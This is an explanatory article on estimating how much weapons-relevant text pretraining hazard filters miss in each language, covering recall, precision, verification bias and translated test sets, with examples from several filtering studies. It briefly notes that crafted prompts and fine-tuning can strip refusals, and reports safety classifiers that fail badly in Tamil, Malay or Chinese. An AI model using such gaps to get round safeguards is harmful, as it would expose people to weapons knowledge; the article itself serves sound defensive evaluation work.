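# Measuring how much hazard filters miss in each language without native expert annotators

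## What a hazard filter is and what recall measures

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a large collection of documents. This pretraining data is mostly text from the web, with books, scientific papers and code added. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained even a small research model on about 410 million English web documents, or some 500 billion tokens. That is too much for people to read, so developers need software to find any kind of text they want to remove.

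A hazard filter is an automatic system that removes weapons-relevant documents from training data. Its recall is the share of those documents that it removes. Measuring recall normally requires people who know the hazard and read the language, and they are hard to find for most languages. No developer seems to have published a weapons-related filter's recall for each language. Much of the evidence on how to estimate it therefore comes from related problems, such as legal document review.

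### Why developers filter

The main argument for filtering training data is that the alternatives are weak. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge inside it. Users can get round refusals with crafted prompts. If the developer has published the model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can also fine-tune it (train it a little further) until the refusals disappear. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) noted in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that erasing knowledge after training has proved difficult too. At Anthropic, they tried removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data and then training from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report, classes this approach as "capability limitation" because it aims to keep the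 model from having the knowledge at all.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences, and then restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time. Those are small specialised models, and the result may not carry over to text. Even so, O'Brien (2026) now holds that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune on the missing material or paste it into the prompt.

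Most frontier laboratories do some basic safety filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, as reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). "Safety filtering" can also refer to steps that are not hazard filters in the sense used here. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms for future work. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what frontier developers had disclosed by 2025 and found no precise account of what they had filtered, how much, or how they had judged the result.

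Even a few misses may matter a lot. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's decisions before filtering. When the error rate was low to begin with, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. The corrupted decisions removed some non-medical text as well as keeping some medical text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misses.

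### How the filters work

A keyword list uses the least computing power of any filter, almost none. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 biology papers that experts had selected, and 6,178 terms remained after a second check. They then flagged every document that contained two or more of those terms. This flagged 8.42% of the web documents, and a great many of those must have been ordinary biology or medicine.

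A trained classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples and gives each document a score. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the hazardous text but also removes more of the harmless text. When O'Brien and colleagues ran a classifier after their keyword list, it removed about 5% of one set of high-quality documents at a very low threshold and about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

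Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model with a written description of the forbidden content and ask whether each document fits it. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on their test documents but cost too much to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier instead.

Pipelines also run filters in stages to save compute. In the two-stage version of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, the keyword list clears more than 90% of documents, and the classifier processes only the rest. The second stage can keep harmless documents that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch hazardous ones that the first stage missed. If the keyword list flags 90% of the hazardous documents and the classifier removes 90% of those, the pipeline removes 81% of the hazardous documents. Running two detectors in parallel and removing whatever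 either one flags can't lower recall compared with using one alone, but it usually removes more harmless text.

None of these designs automatically works in a new language. A keyword list only matches text in the language and script of its terms, except for scientific names and abbreviations that many languages share. A classifier or prompted model may or may not have learned enough of another language to work in it, and its scores alone are not enough to tell.

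### The basic measures

A target document is one that the filter should remove under a stated definition. In a hypothetical example, a language has 10,000,000 documents in the training collection, of which 1,000 are targets. The filter removes 50,000 documents, including 800 targets.

| | Target documents | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 800 | 49,200 | 50,000 |
| Kept | 200 | 9,949,800 | 9,950,000 |
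| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The 200 targets in the kept row are the misses. Four measures follow from the table.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | targets ÷ all documents | 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall | targets removed ÷ all targets | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | targets removed ÷ all documents removed | 800 ÷ 50,000 = 1.6% |
| Miss rate among kept documents | misses ÷ all documents kept | 200 ÷ 9,950,000 ≈ 0.002%, about 1 in 50,000 |

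A precision of 1.6% here means that the developer removes 49,200 harmless documents, about half a percent of the language's text, along with 800 targets. That would be terrible for many uses, but some developers will gladly accept it to get rid of the targets. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much so as to miss less. Recall alone isn't enough to judge a filter either, since a filter that deletes everything has a recall of 100%.

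The share of targets that the filter missed is one minus recall, or 20% here. It is easily confused with elusion, which is what lawyers who review documents call the share of kept documents that are targets. Elusion here is only 1 in 50,000, mainly because targets are rare. With no filter at all, it would equal the prevalence, 1 in 10,000, which also sounds low. A developer who announces that hazardous text makes up less than a hundredth of a percent of the final training data has given almost no information about the filter unless the prevalence beforehand is also known.

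Accuracy, the share of all documents that the filter handles correctly, is an even worse measure. The filter in the example correctly removes 800 targets and keeps 9,949,800 other documents, so its accuracy is 99.51%. A filter that removed nothing would score higher, at 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 targets.

### What counts as a target

All of these figures depend on an agreed definition of a target document, and reasonable people define it differently. A narrow definition might include only text with operational detail that would directly help someone carry out a harmful act. A broad one might include general dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that is useful in medicine and research but could also be used in a weapons programme.

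Suppose the 1,000 targets in the example meet the narrow definition, and 20,000 documents, including those 1,000, meet the broad one. Suppose also that 6,000 of the 50,000 removed documents meet the broad definition. For the same removed documents, recall is then 80% under the narrow definition and 30% under the broad one, while precision is 1.6% and 12%, respectively. In other cases, recall could be higher under the broad definition, since textbook prose full of familiar terms may be easier to detect than a terse technical note.

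Published work has mostly avoided the problem. O'Brien and colleagues tied their target to WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions whose biology content is a fairly harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. They acknowledge that a real deployment would have to settle hard boundary cases, but write, "We do not confront this challenge here". That is a sensible choice for a research study, but it means that their recall figure measures how much text resembling the material behind one benchmark the filter catches. A developer worried about a narrower or wider range of material would get a different number from the same filter.

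Even a perfect topic definition may not cover everything a developer wants to remove, which is text that makes the model more capable in the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their classifiers to find text that contains knowledge of the subject. These two kinds of text overlap heavily, but some passages may improve a capability without mentioning the subject, and a count of on-topic documents leaves those out.

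Inconsistent definitions also distort comparisons between languages. If annotators apply the broad definition to Swahili documents and the narrow one to Polish documents, recall will differ between the two languages even if the filter works equally well in both.

### What counts as one

A recall figure also depends on the unit counted. Most filters act on whole documents, so it is natural to count documents, but a document can be a paragraph or a book. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could not process long documents whole, so O'Brien and colleagues split them into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This treats a long report with one suspect passage the same as a report that is suspect throughout.

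Short passages within a document can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional bits of French in its mostly English training documents. For this reason, they filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, and find that this preserves more harmless knowledge for the same loss of unwanted knowledge.

An invented example shows how much the unit counted can affect recall. Suppose a developer wants to remove text about beekeeping, and the collection has ten documents on the subject, six of which are copies of one leaflet.

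| Target documents | Tokens in total | Distinct facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies of one leaflet | 3,000 | 2 | removed |
| Two short articles | 2,000 | 4 | removed |
| One short article | 1,000 | 2 | kept |
| One handbook chapter | 14,000 | 12 | kept |

No fact appears in more than one row. The filter removed eight of the ten documents, so its recall is 80%. If the copies of the leaflet count as one document, it removed three of five, and recall is 60%. Recall is 25% by tokens (5,000 of 20,000) and 30% by distinct facts (6 of 20). The filter missed the chapter, which contains most of the collection's information about bees.

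Facts also differ from documents in that a fact is gone only when every copy of it is gone. If the filter had missed one of the six leaflets, recall by documents would have fallen from 80% to 70%. Both of the leaflet's facts would have survived, and recall by facts would have fallen from 30% to 20%.

Facts are probably the best of the four units for judging what a model could learn, but they are by far the hardest to count, because someone has to decide what a single fact is and then trace it through every document. Documents are the practical choice, so "recall" on its own means recall by documents, with each document counted as often as it occurs in the collection.

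### The two unknowns

With a real filter, the developer starts with only part of the first table. The totals of removed and kept documents come free from the filter's own records, and someone can find the number of targets removed by labelling the 50,000 removed documents, or a sample of them. The misses are the difficulty. Written so as to show where they enter, the formula is:

recall = targets removed ÷ (targets removed + miss rate among kept documents × documents kept)

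The filter keeps so many documents that a tiny change in the miss rate changes recall a lot. At 1 miss in 50,000 kept documents, recall is 80%. At 1 in 10,000 it would be about 45%, and at 1 in 100,000 about 89%.

One unknown is which documents to read. Someone reading random documents that the filter kept would read about 50,000 for every miss found, and would need to find many misses to get a stable estimate. Reading only the removed documents is much faster, but it measures precision and doesn't reveal any misses.

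The other unknown is who can label the documents correctly. Suppose a reader recognises every target but wrongly labels one harmless document in a thousand as a target. Across all the kept documents, this reader would report the 200 real misses together with about 9,950 false ones. Relying on those labels would put the filter's recall at about 7% instead of 80%. In a language with few qualified annotators, the developer may have no more accurate reader to check the labels.

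## How the recall of English filters has been measured

Recall should be easiest to measure in English, which has more subject experts, labelled papers and capable language models than any other language. But the published scores for hazard filters come from test documents that differ a lot from the web pages a filter has to sort. The two best-documented cases are the filter in *Deep Ignorance* and the one Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic.

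### The labelled documents

O'Brien and colleagues needed documents already sorted into targets and non-targets. The makers of the WMDP exam had collected 24,453 research papers close to its biology questions and 66,360 papers on general biology, all from the biomedical index PubMed. O'Brien and colleagues treated the papers close to the exam as targets and the general ones as non-targets, and added non-targets from other fields, such as law, economics and physics.

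Almost all of this is scientific writing, and they acknowledge that a classifier trained on it may struggle with other kinds of text. To widen the range, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, rewrite each target paper as a lecture, an article and an exam. It did the same for some of the general biology papers. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages. They then divided everything into training, validation and test parts, keeping all versions of a paper in the same part. The test part looked like this:

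| Test documents | Targets | Non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other source documents | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten versions | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The 6,178 terms in the keyword list came from the 15,231 target papers in the training part. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, a cut-off chosen using the validation part. For the second stage, they trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads text but does not generate it, on all 198,184 training documents. They set its threshold at 0.0105, so it removes a document even when the estimated chance that the document is a target is little more than 1%.

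They scored the keyword list on the papers and rewrites alone, and then again with the web pages added.

| | Papers and rewrites | With web pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Precision if a filter removed everything | 43% | 36% |

The last row reflects the test sets, in which targets are very common, so a precision of 58% is only modestly better than removing everything. The version of the paper that O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 repeats these scores. Neither version's account of how they built the filters gives corresponding scores for the ModernBERT stage. The recall of the two-stage pipeline can be no higher than the list's.

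### Where the 98% comes from

On the papers and rewrites, a recall of 98.02% means that the list missed about 194 of 9,782 targets. This shows that the list generalises to papers that its makers did not use to build it. But those papers came from the same collection as the ones that supplied the terms, so they cover the same topics in the same technical vocabulary, and a keyword list works by matching vocabulary.

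Beekeeping is again a harmless example. A list of terms compiled from half of a journal's articles on bee diseases will probably find nearly all of the other half, but it might do much worse on forum posts by hobbyists, who describe the same diseases in everyday words. Testing the list on the journal's other articles would not reveal this problem.

The rewrites test the word list less than they seem to, because they change the form of the text but will keep many of the words that the list matches. The model was instructed to "Keep all technical terminology" in the lecture version, and to write questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper in the exam version. The rewrites are a more demanding test for a classifier that might have learned to recognise the layout of a scientific paper. They also make the test set look bigger than it is. With about three rewrites for each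 original, the 9,782 targets come from only 2,444 papers, so one paper with unusual vocabulary can produce four misses.

The web pages are the only test documents that resemble most of the pretraining data. Adding them raised recall slightly, because the list flagged every web page in the test set, whether or not it was a target. With the web pages included, a recall of 98.21% on 10,809 targets means about 194 misses, the same as without them, so the list must have caught all 1,027 web targets. The precision figures imply that false alarms rose from about 6,900 to about 13,500, an increase that almost exactly matches the 6,637 non-target web pages.

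O'Brien and colleagues chose the pages for Llama to label from those the keyword list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch every harmful page among them. This made sense for training the second stage, which has to sort such pages. But the pages can't be used to measure the list's recall, because they include none that the list missed.

### Verification bias

When people check only the documents that a filter has flagged, they don't see what it missed. This error is called verification bias, a term from medicine. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who screened positive, they never find the sick patients whom the screening missed, and the screening looks better than it is.

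If every test target is selected with the filter's own list, measured recall is 100% however much the filter misses. The effect is smaller in *Deep Ignorance* because most of the test targets are papers and rewrites that were not selected with the list. Even so, the second test would have given 98.21% whether the list caught half of the target pages on the web or a tenth of them. Adding another 10,000 web targets selected with the list would have raised measured recall to 99% with no change to the filter.

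The flagged pages are still good evidence about precision. Across the training, validation and test parts, Llama labelled 8,538 of 74,865 flagged web pages as targets, or about 11%. If those pages are typical and Llama's labels are right, 11% is a much better estimate of the list's precision on web text than the 44% or 58% from the test sets.

It also allows a rough calculation of how much remains unknown. The list flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or some 34.5 million. If 11% of those were targets, it removed about 3.9 million targets and kept about 375 million documents. Recall then depends on how common targets are among the kept documents. The rates below are invented:

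| Targets among kept documents | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | about 3,750,000 | 51% |

The published scores don't rule out any of these rows, but a random check of kept documents could. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure their filters' performance on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would be a major challenge. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since models trained on the filtered data scored close to chance on the WMDP-Bio exam. The argument is reasonable and avoids verification bias, but it depends on how well a multiple-choice exam detects a model's knowledge.

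O'Brien and colleagues read some of the removed documents. The false alarms included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Such examples help improve precision but contain no information about misses. In a later summary of the work, they wrote that they had come to see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering, because removing so much harmless text had done so little damage to the models. If they are right, the most important quantity is the miss rate, which their test sets measure worst.

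These measurements cover only English. O'Brien and colleagues filtered DCLM, an English web corpus, and trained the ModernBERT classifier only on English text. The only evidence about another language comes from translation exercises in the documents used for the language model's last phase of training. The two-stage filter wrongly removed one set of English sentences with French translations, including a passage about drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the classifier's English-only training contributed to such false alarms, but these errors don't show how much hazardous French text the filter would have missed.

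### Anthropic's synthetic test set

Chen and colleagues started with no labelled documents at all. They wanted to compare six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Method | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, scores the document |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written description of the forbidden content |
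| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | One model has had extra training on harmful documents; text that it predicts much better than an ordinary model counts as harmful |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, but the specialised model sees harmful documents in its prompt instead of in training |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier scores the document from its words and pairs of adjacent words |
| Named entities | Software measures how densely names from a list of warning terms occur |

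They created test documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer exam questions. The harmless documents were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful documents, they gave WMDP questions to a version of the model without the usual training to refuse. Each document's label therefore depended on the question it answered. They scored every method except the named-entity list, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

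The prompted classifier came first with an F1 score of 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier second with 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Many combinations of precision and recall give the same F1. An F1 of 0.94 could mean a recall of 100% and a precision of 89%, or the reverse. These filters are very different for a developer worried about misses, because the first misses nothing and the second misses about one target in nine.

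This test set avoids verification bias because no filter helped choose the documents. Its weakness is that a model wrote them, as answers to exam questions. Such answers are short and stay on their subject, while a real web page may contain a relevant passage within a long discussion of something else. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage, since it used the same model.

The ranking did not hold on real data. Chen and colleagues filtered the pretraining corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, which takes less compute, both alone and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained models on the filtered data and tested them on WMDP questions. The fine-tuned classifier alone lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%). With the prompted classifier added, filtering slightly raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

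The slight rise could be noise, since each accuracy figure in the main comparison has a margin of about 0.4 points. The failure to lower performance at all is harder to dismiss as noise. Part of the cause may be that a second step that re-examines flagged documents can return some of them to the training data but cannot remove any more. But if the prompted classifier had been as good on real documents as on the synthetic ones, it should have returned mostly harmless text. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They add that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

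They also tried removing any document that either the fine-tuned classifier or the named-entity list flagged. This brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier was already catching most of the text that contained those names. The result is weak evidence of good recall on text containing the listed names, and no evidence about recall on other hazardous text. Chen and colleagues also report that they read samples of the documents the filter had flagged and found them correctly flagged. Like the web pages in *Deep Ignorance*, this check can't show how much hazardous text the filter missed.

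If a synthetic test set can rank filters in the wrong order in English, its translation may well do the same in another language.

### Evaluations published in 2026

Rathi and Radford came closer to testing a filter on the text it would have to sort. They tested their classifier for medical documents on pages from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of English educational web pages on which they trained their models, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.941, which is consistent with any recall between 89% and 100%. Testing on these pages removes the gap between synthetic and real documents, but the score measures agreement with Claude, which makes mistakes.

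For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1. That can be a poor choice when misses matter more than false alarms. Suppose one threshold gives 85% recall and 85% precision, and a lower one gives 99% recall and 45% precision. Their F1 scores are 0.85 and 0.62, so anyone choosing by F1 would pick the first, which misses fifteen times as many targets. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu, but they removed the highest-scoring documents until 20% of the tokens were gone. This rule fixes how much text the filter removes, but not what share of the targets it catches.

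Verification bias persists in newer work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of a classifier that rates web documents for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) and flags those rated 3 or above as harmful. Re-annotation lowered the ratings of 85% of the flagged documents that the classifier had rated 3 and 98% of those it had rated 4. In a sample of 1,000 documents rated 3 or 4, only three turned out to be severe. The classifier therefore rarely underestimated harm within the flagged set, but the audit would have missed any harmful documents rated 2 or below because they were not in that set.

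None of these evaluations seems to give a filter's recall by language. This is unsurprising for the two medical filters, since FineWeb-Edu is an English collection. Companies' documents tend to be much less detailed. The passage on safety filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no recall figure for any language. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that year that it had filtered an open-weights model's training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about such work.

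Results by language do exist for other kinds of safety software. *SITO* (2026) reports a test of a commercial service that checks messages for harms such as scams and bullying, with separate results for English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. In English the service caught 88.6% of the harmful cases. It wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless cases in English and 4.3% of those originally written in Ukrainian, although the margins of error overlap. A test like this is easier to build than one for a hazard filter, because an ordinary speaker of Ukrainian can usually recognise a scam.

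All seven false alarms in original Ukrainian text came from a set of 36 harmless messages that differed only slightly from harmful ones. The service flagged none of the 12 translated messages of this kind. With so few messages, the difference may be due to chance, but a test built only from the translations would have shown no false alarms on such messages.

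## Translated and synthetic test sets

A developer with experts only in English can build a labelled test set for another language by translating an English one. The method has five steps.

1. People who know the hazard label English documents as targets or non-targets, under a written definition.
2. A machine translates every document into each language under test.
3. Each translation keeps the label of its original.
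4. The filter processes every version, at the threshold that the developer uses on the real training data.
5. For each language, the developer works out what share of the targets the filter removed, and what share of the non-targets.

A filter that has seen little Basque may give all Basque text a high score, and only the translated non-targets would reveal this.

The method is cheap, and one set of expert labels works for every language the translator covers. Its weakness is that it measures recall on translations, while the filter mostly has to sort documents originally written in the target language.

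### A precedent from educational text

The closest published precedent is a filter for educational value. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes JQL, a method for selecting good training text in many languages. The researchers started with 511 English web pages that a language model had already scored from 0 (no educational value) to 5, taking 100 pages at each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 available at 5. After a training session, fifteen people from their laboratory rated the pages again, with three people rating each page. A majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of the pages.

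DeepL, a commercial translation service, translated the pages into 22 European languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o translated them into another 13. A language detector removed GPT-4o translations that were in the wrong language, at most nine pages per language.

The filter first uses a ready-made embedding model to turn a page into a list of numbers, which is similar for texts with the same meaning in different languages. A small network then turns the numbers into a score. Ali and colleagues trained this network on web pages in all 35 languages, using scores generated by large language models. They compared its output with the human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the filter puts the pages in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best version averaged 0.744 across the 35 languages.

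Irish, Maltese and Basque fell noticeably behind. Ali and colleagues suspect that the embedding model was trained on too little text in them. But GPT-4o translated all three, so poor translations may account for part of the drop. GPT-4o also translated ten languages that did not fall behind, including Catalan and Portuguese, but it probably translates those better. Each language had only one translator, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the filter and how much from the translation.

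The study used rank correlation to measure how well a filter orders pages by educational value. This differs considerably from measuring a hazard filter's recall, which depends on the score threshold. Suppose a filter gives targets a score of 0.9 and other documents 0.2 in English, but 0.45 and 0.1 in Basque. The ranking is perfect in both languages, but with a threshold of 0.5, recall is 100% in English and zero in Basque.

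Ali and colleagues saw something similar among the language models they considered as sources of training scores. Gemma 3 was the best at ranking pages but among the worst at giving them the right score, because its scores tended to be a point too high. They therefore dropped fixed thresholds and kept a fixed share of the highest-ranked pages. That suits a quality filter, but a hazard filter that removed the same share of pages in every language would work equally well in all of them only if targets were equally common in all of them, and nobody knows whether they are.

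Test documents also need to be about as long as the real ones, because short passages can't show what a filter misses when it reads only the start of a page. The filter did about 7 percentage points better when it could read up to 8,192 tokens of a page instead of the first 512, and up to 12 points better in languages such as Irish and Maltese. One possible reason is that models split text in less common languages into more tokens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the three model families they studied. At that rate, a filter that stops after 512 tokens reads less than half as much of a Greek document as of an English one.

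### Comparing the same documents in two languages

A translated test set contains the same documents in every language, so the developer can compare results document by document. In an invented example, experts label 500 English documents as targets, and the developer runs the filter on both the originals and their translations.

| | Caught in translation | Missed in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
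| Caught in English | 420 | 60 | 480 |
| Missed in English | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

Recall is 96% in English and 86% in translation. Subject, level of detail and the expert's label can't explain the gap, because they are the same for each document and its translation. If the two languages had separate test sets, the gap might only mean that one set was harder, perhaps because its documents were terser or on more obscure subjects.

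McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it instead. The filter treated 430 documents the same way in both languages (420 caught and 10 missed), and these contain no information about the difference. The other 70 changed. If translation had no effect on the filter, each of the 70 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 35 and 35. It is 60 and 10. The test statistic is:

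(60 − 10)² ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 35.7

By chance alone, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 60 to 10 would occur less than once in a billion tries. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 13 percentage points.

*SITO*, the test of a commercial message-checking service, used this design for 238 English cases and their Ukrainian translations. The service judged 4 cases correctly only in English and 7 only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). The service could still be anywhere from about 1.5 points worse in Ukrainian to 4 points better, so the result does not prove that it works equally well in both languages. The figures also combine harmful and harmless cases, so they measure overall accuracy. A developer interested in recall would run the test on the harmful cases alone, which would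 halve the sample.

The *SITO* figures also show that comparing unpaired cases can exaggerate the difference between languages. The service caught 94.1% of the harmful cases translated into Ukrainian and 88.6% of all the English ones, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. The paired cases limit any Ukrainian advantage to less than that, so part of the gap must come from which English cases were translated.

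Pairing each original with its translation measures the effect of the language together with the effect of anything the translator did to the text. The distinction hardly matters when a filter fails completely on the translations. For *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,341 messages in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, keeping the original labels. They ran 13 safety filters on all four versions. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for four of the filters.

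| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

WildGuard's F1 of 2.3% in Tamil means it caught only about 1% of the harmful messages, unless nearly everything it flagged was harmless. The Amazon filter did even worse in Chinese. Language experts rated the Chinese translations almost as highly as ones that people had checked, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the Chinese result.

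The high F1 scores are less informative than they look, because about 77% of the messages are harmful. A filter that flagged every message would score about 87%, slightly above the best score any of the 13 filters achieved in any language. The labels also come from a majority vote of three language models, which the researchers first compared with human annotators on 50 examples.

### What translation does to the text

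Most gaps in recall will be closer to ten points than to a total collapse, and for gaps that small, the translator's choices matter. A careless translator may render a beekeeper's "smoker", a device for calming bees, as a person who smokes, and a "super", a box that holds honeycomb, as an adjective meaning excellent. The translated document would then lack the technical terms by which an expert or a filter would recognise its subject, and measured recall would be too low. If the translator instead leaves difficult terms in English, an English keyword list will still match them, and measured recall will be higher than it is on native documents that use local terms.

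A translator may also tone the text down. Chua and colleagues note that most standard translation models either sanitise toxic content, because of their own safety filters, or misread regional slang. To counter this, they gave their translation model examples that language professionals had selected and corrected over three rounds. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) chose Google's translation service partly because it does not refuse harmful text, whereas language models sometimes do. If a translator leaves out the dangerous detail, the text becomes harmless but is still labelled as a target document, so the filter's correct decision to keep it is counted as a miss.

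Even an accurate translation tends to follow the sentence patterns of the original and to use standard words where a native writer might use regional or informal ones. This probably makes translations easier for a filter trained mostly on English. *SITO* offers a rough check. The service caught 94.1% of the harmful cases translated into Ukrainian and 92.6% of those written directly in Ukrainian, with widely overlapping margins of error. But the two groups contain different cases, and language models wrote both, so the result provides little evidence about text by Ukrainian speakers.

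I think the most serious problem with a translated test set is that it can contain only material first written in English. It leaves out, for example, a Slovenian manual on a type of hive used only in Slovenia, or a forum thread in which Slovenian beekeepers use their own slang for the hive.

Joshi and colleagues tried to narrow this gap for ordinary safety data, such as offensive jokes. Before translation, they had a language model adapt culturally specific English examples to each target culture by changing details such as names, foods and festivals. Another model rated the rewrites 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some were unchanged or only superficially edited. This method may help with insults, but it can't supply technical knowledge that exists only in another language, which is where a hazard filter may be weakest.

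### When the translator is related to the filter

A test can also go wrong because the filter is already adapted to the translator's style. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three versions of a base language model further on Greek text to make them reason in Greek. They then tested all four models on school word problems from GSM8K, an English collection. People had translated 250 of the problems, and a commercial language model translated another 1,095.

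| Model | Correct on human translations | Correct on machine translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.6% | 90.7% | −4.9 |
| Trained on a subset of the reasoning examples | 94.0% | 95.1% | +1.1 |
| Trained on all the reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% | +1.7 |
| Trained in two phases | 87.6% | 90.4% | +2.8 |

The base model scored highest of the four on the human translations, but two of the trained versions beat it by more than four points on the machine translations. The model that translated the problems had also written the mathematical reasoning in the training data, so the trained versions, unlike the base model, had been trained on its Greek. The usual contamination check looks for test items that also occur in the training data, so it would miss this overlap in style.

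The two sets contain different problems, so some of the differences may reflect difficulty. But difficulty alone should have moved all four models' scores in the same direction, and the scores did not all move the same way. The experiment measured correct answers, not a filter's recall, but the same mechanism could easily affect a filter. A natural way for a developer to make an English filter multilingual is to translate its training documents. If the developer then translates the test documents with the same system, the filter will look better than it would on native text.

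Joshi and colleagues may have seen this when they compared their safety filter with a rival, PolyGuard. Both teams used machine translation to build their data. PolyGuard scored higher on its own test prompts, with an F1 of 84.7% against 79.3%, while the new filter scored slightly higher on its own, with 85.2% against 84.9%. These results are only suggestive, because each filter may simply reflect its makers' definition of harm.

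The developer can take this precaution cheaply by using a machine translator unrelated to the filter and its training data, or better, two of them, and paying people to translate a few hundred of the documents as a control. The 250-item Greek control was enough to expose a five-point error. The human translators need to know the language and the vocabulary of the field, but they don't have to judge what is hazardous.

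### Discarding bad translations

One automatic method for cleaning translated data can inflate recall when applied to a test set. Joshi and colleagues translated each item back into English, had an English safety classifier label both the original and the back-translation, and kept the item only if the two labels matched. They acknowledge that errors in the back-translation also cause items to be discarded, but they were mainly building training data, where losing some good examples does little harm.

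In the example of 500 targets, the filter caught 430 translations and missed 70. Suppose the back-translation check discards 10 of the caught translations and 40 of the missed ones.

| | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All translations | 430 | 70 | 86% |
| After the check | 420 | 30 | 93% |

The filter's measured recall has risen by seven points, though the filter hasn't changed. Whether the new figure is a better or worse estimate depends on why the 40 missed documents failed the check. If the translator had destroyed their hazardous content, they were no longer targets and discarding them was right. If the translations were sound but the English classifier failed to recognise difficult text after a second translation, the check has removed the hardest documents from the test.

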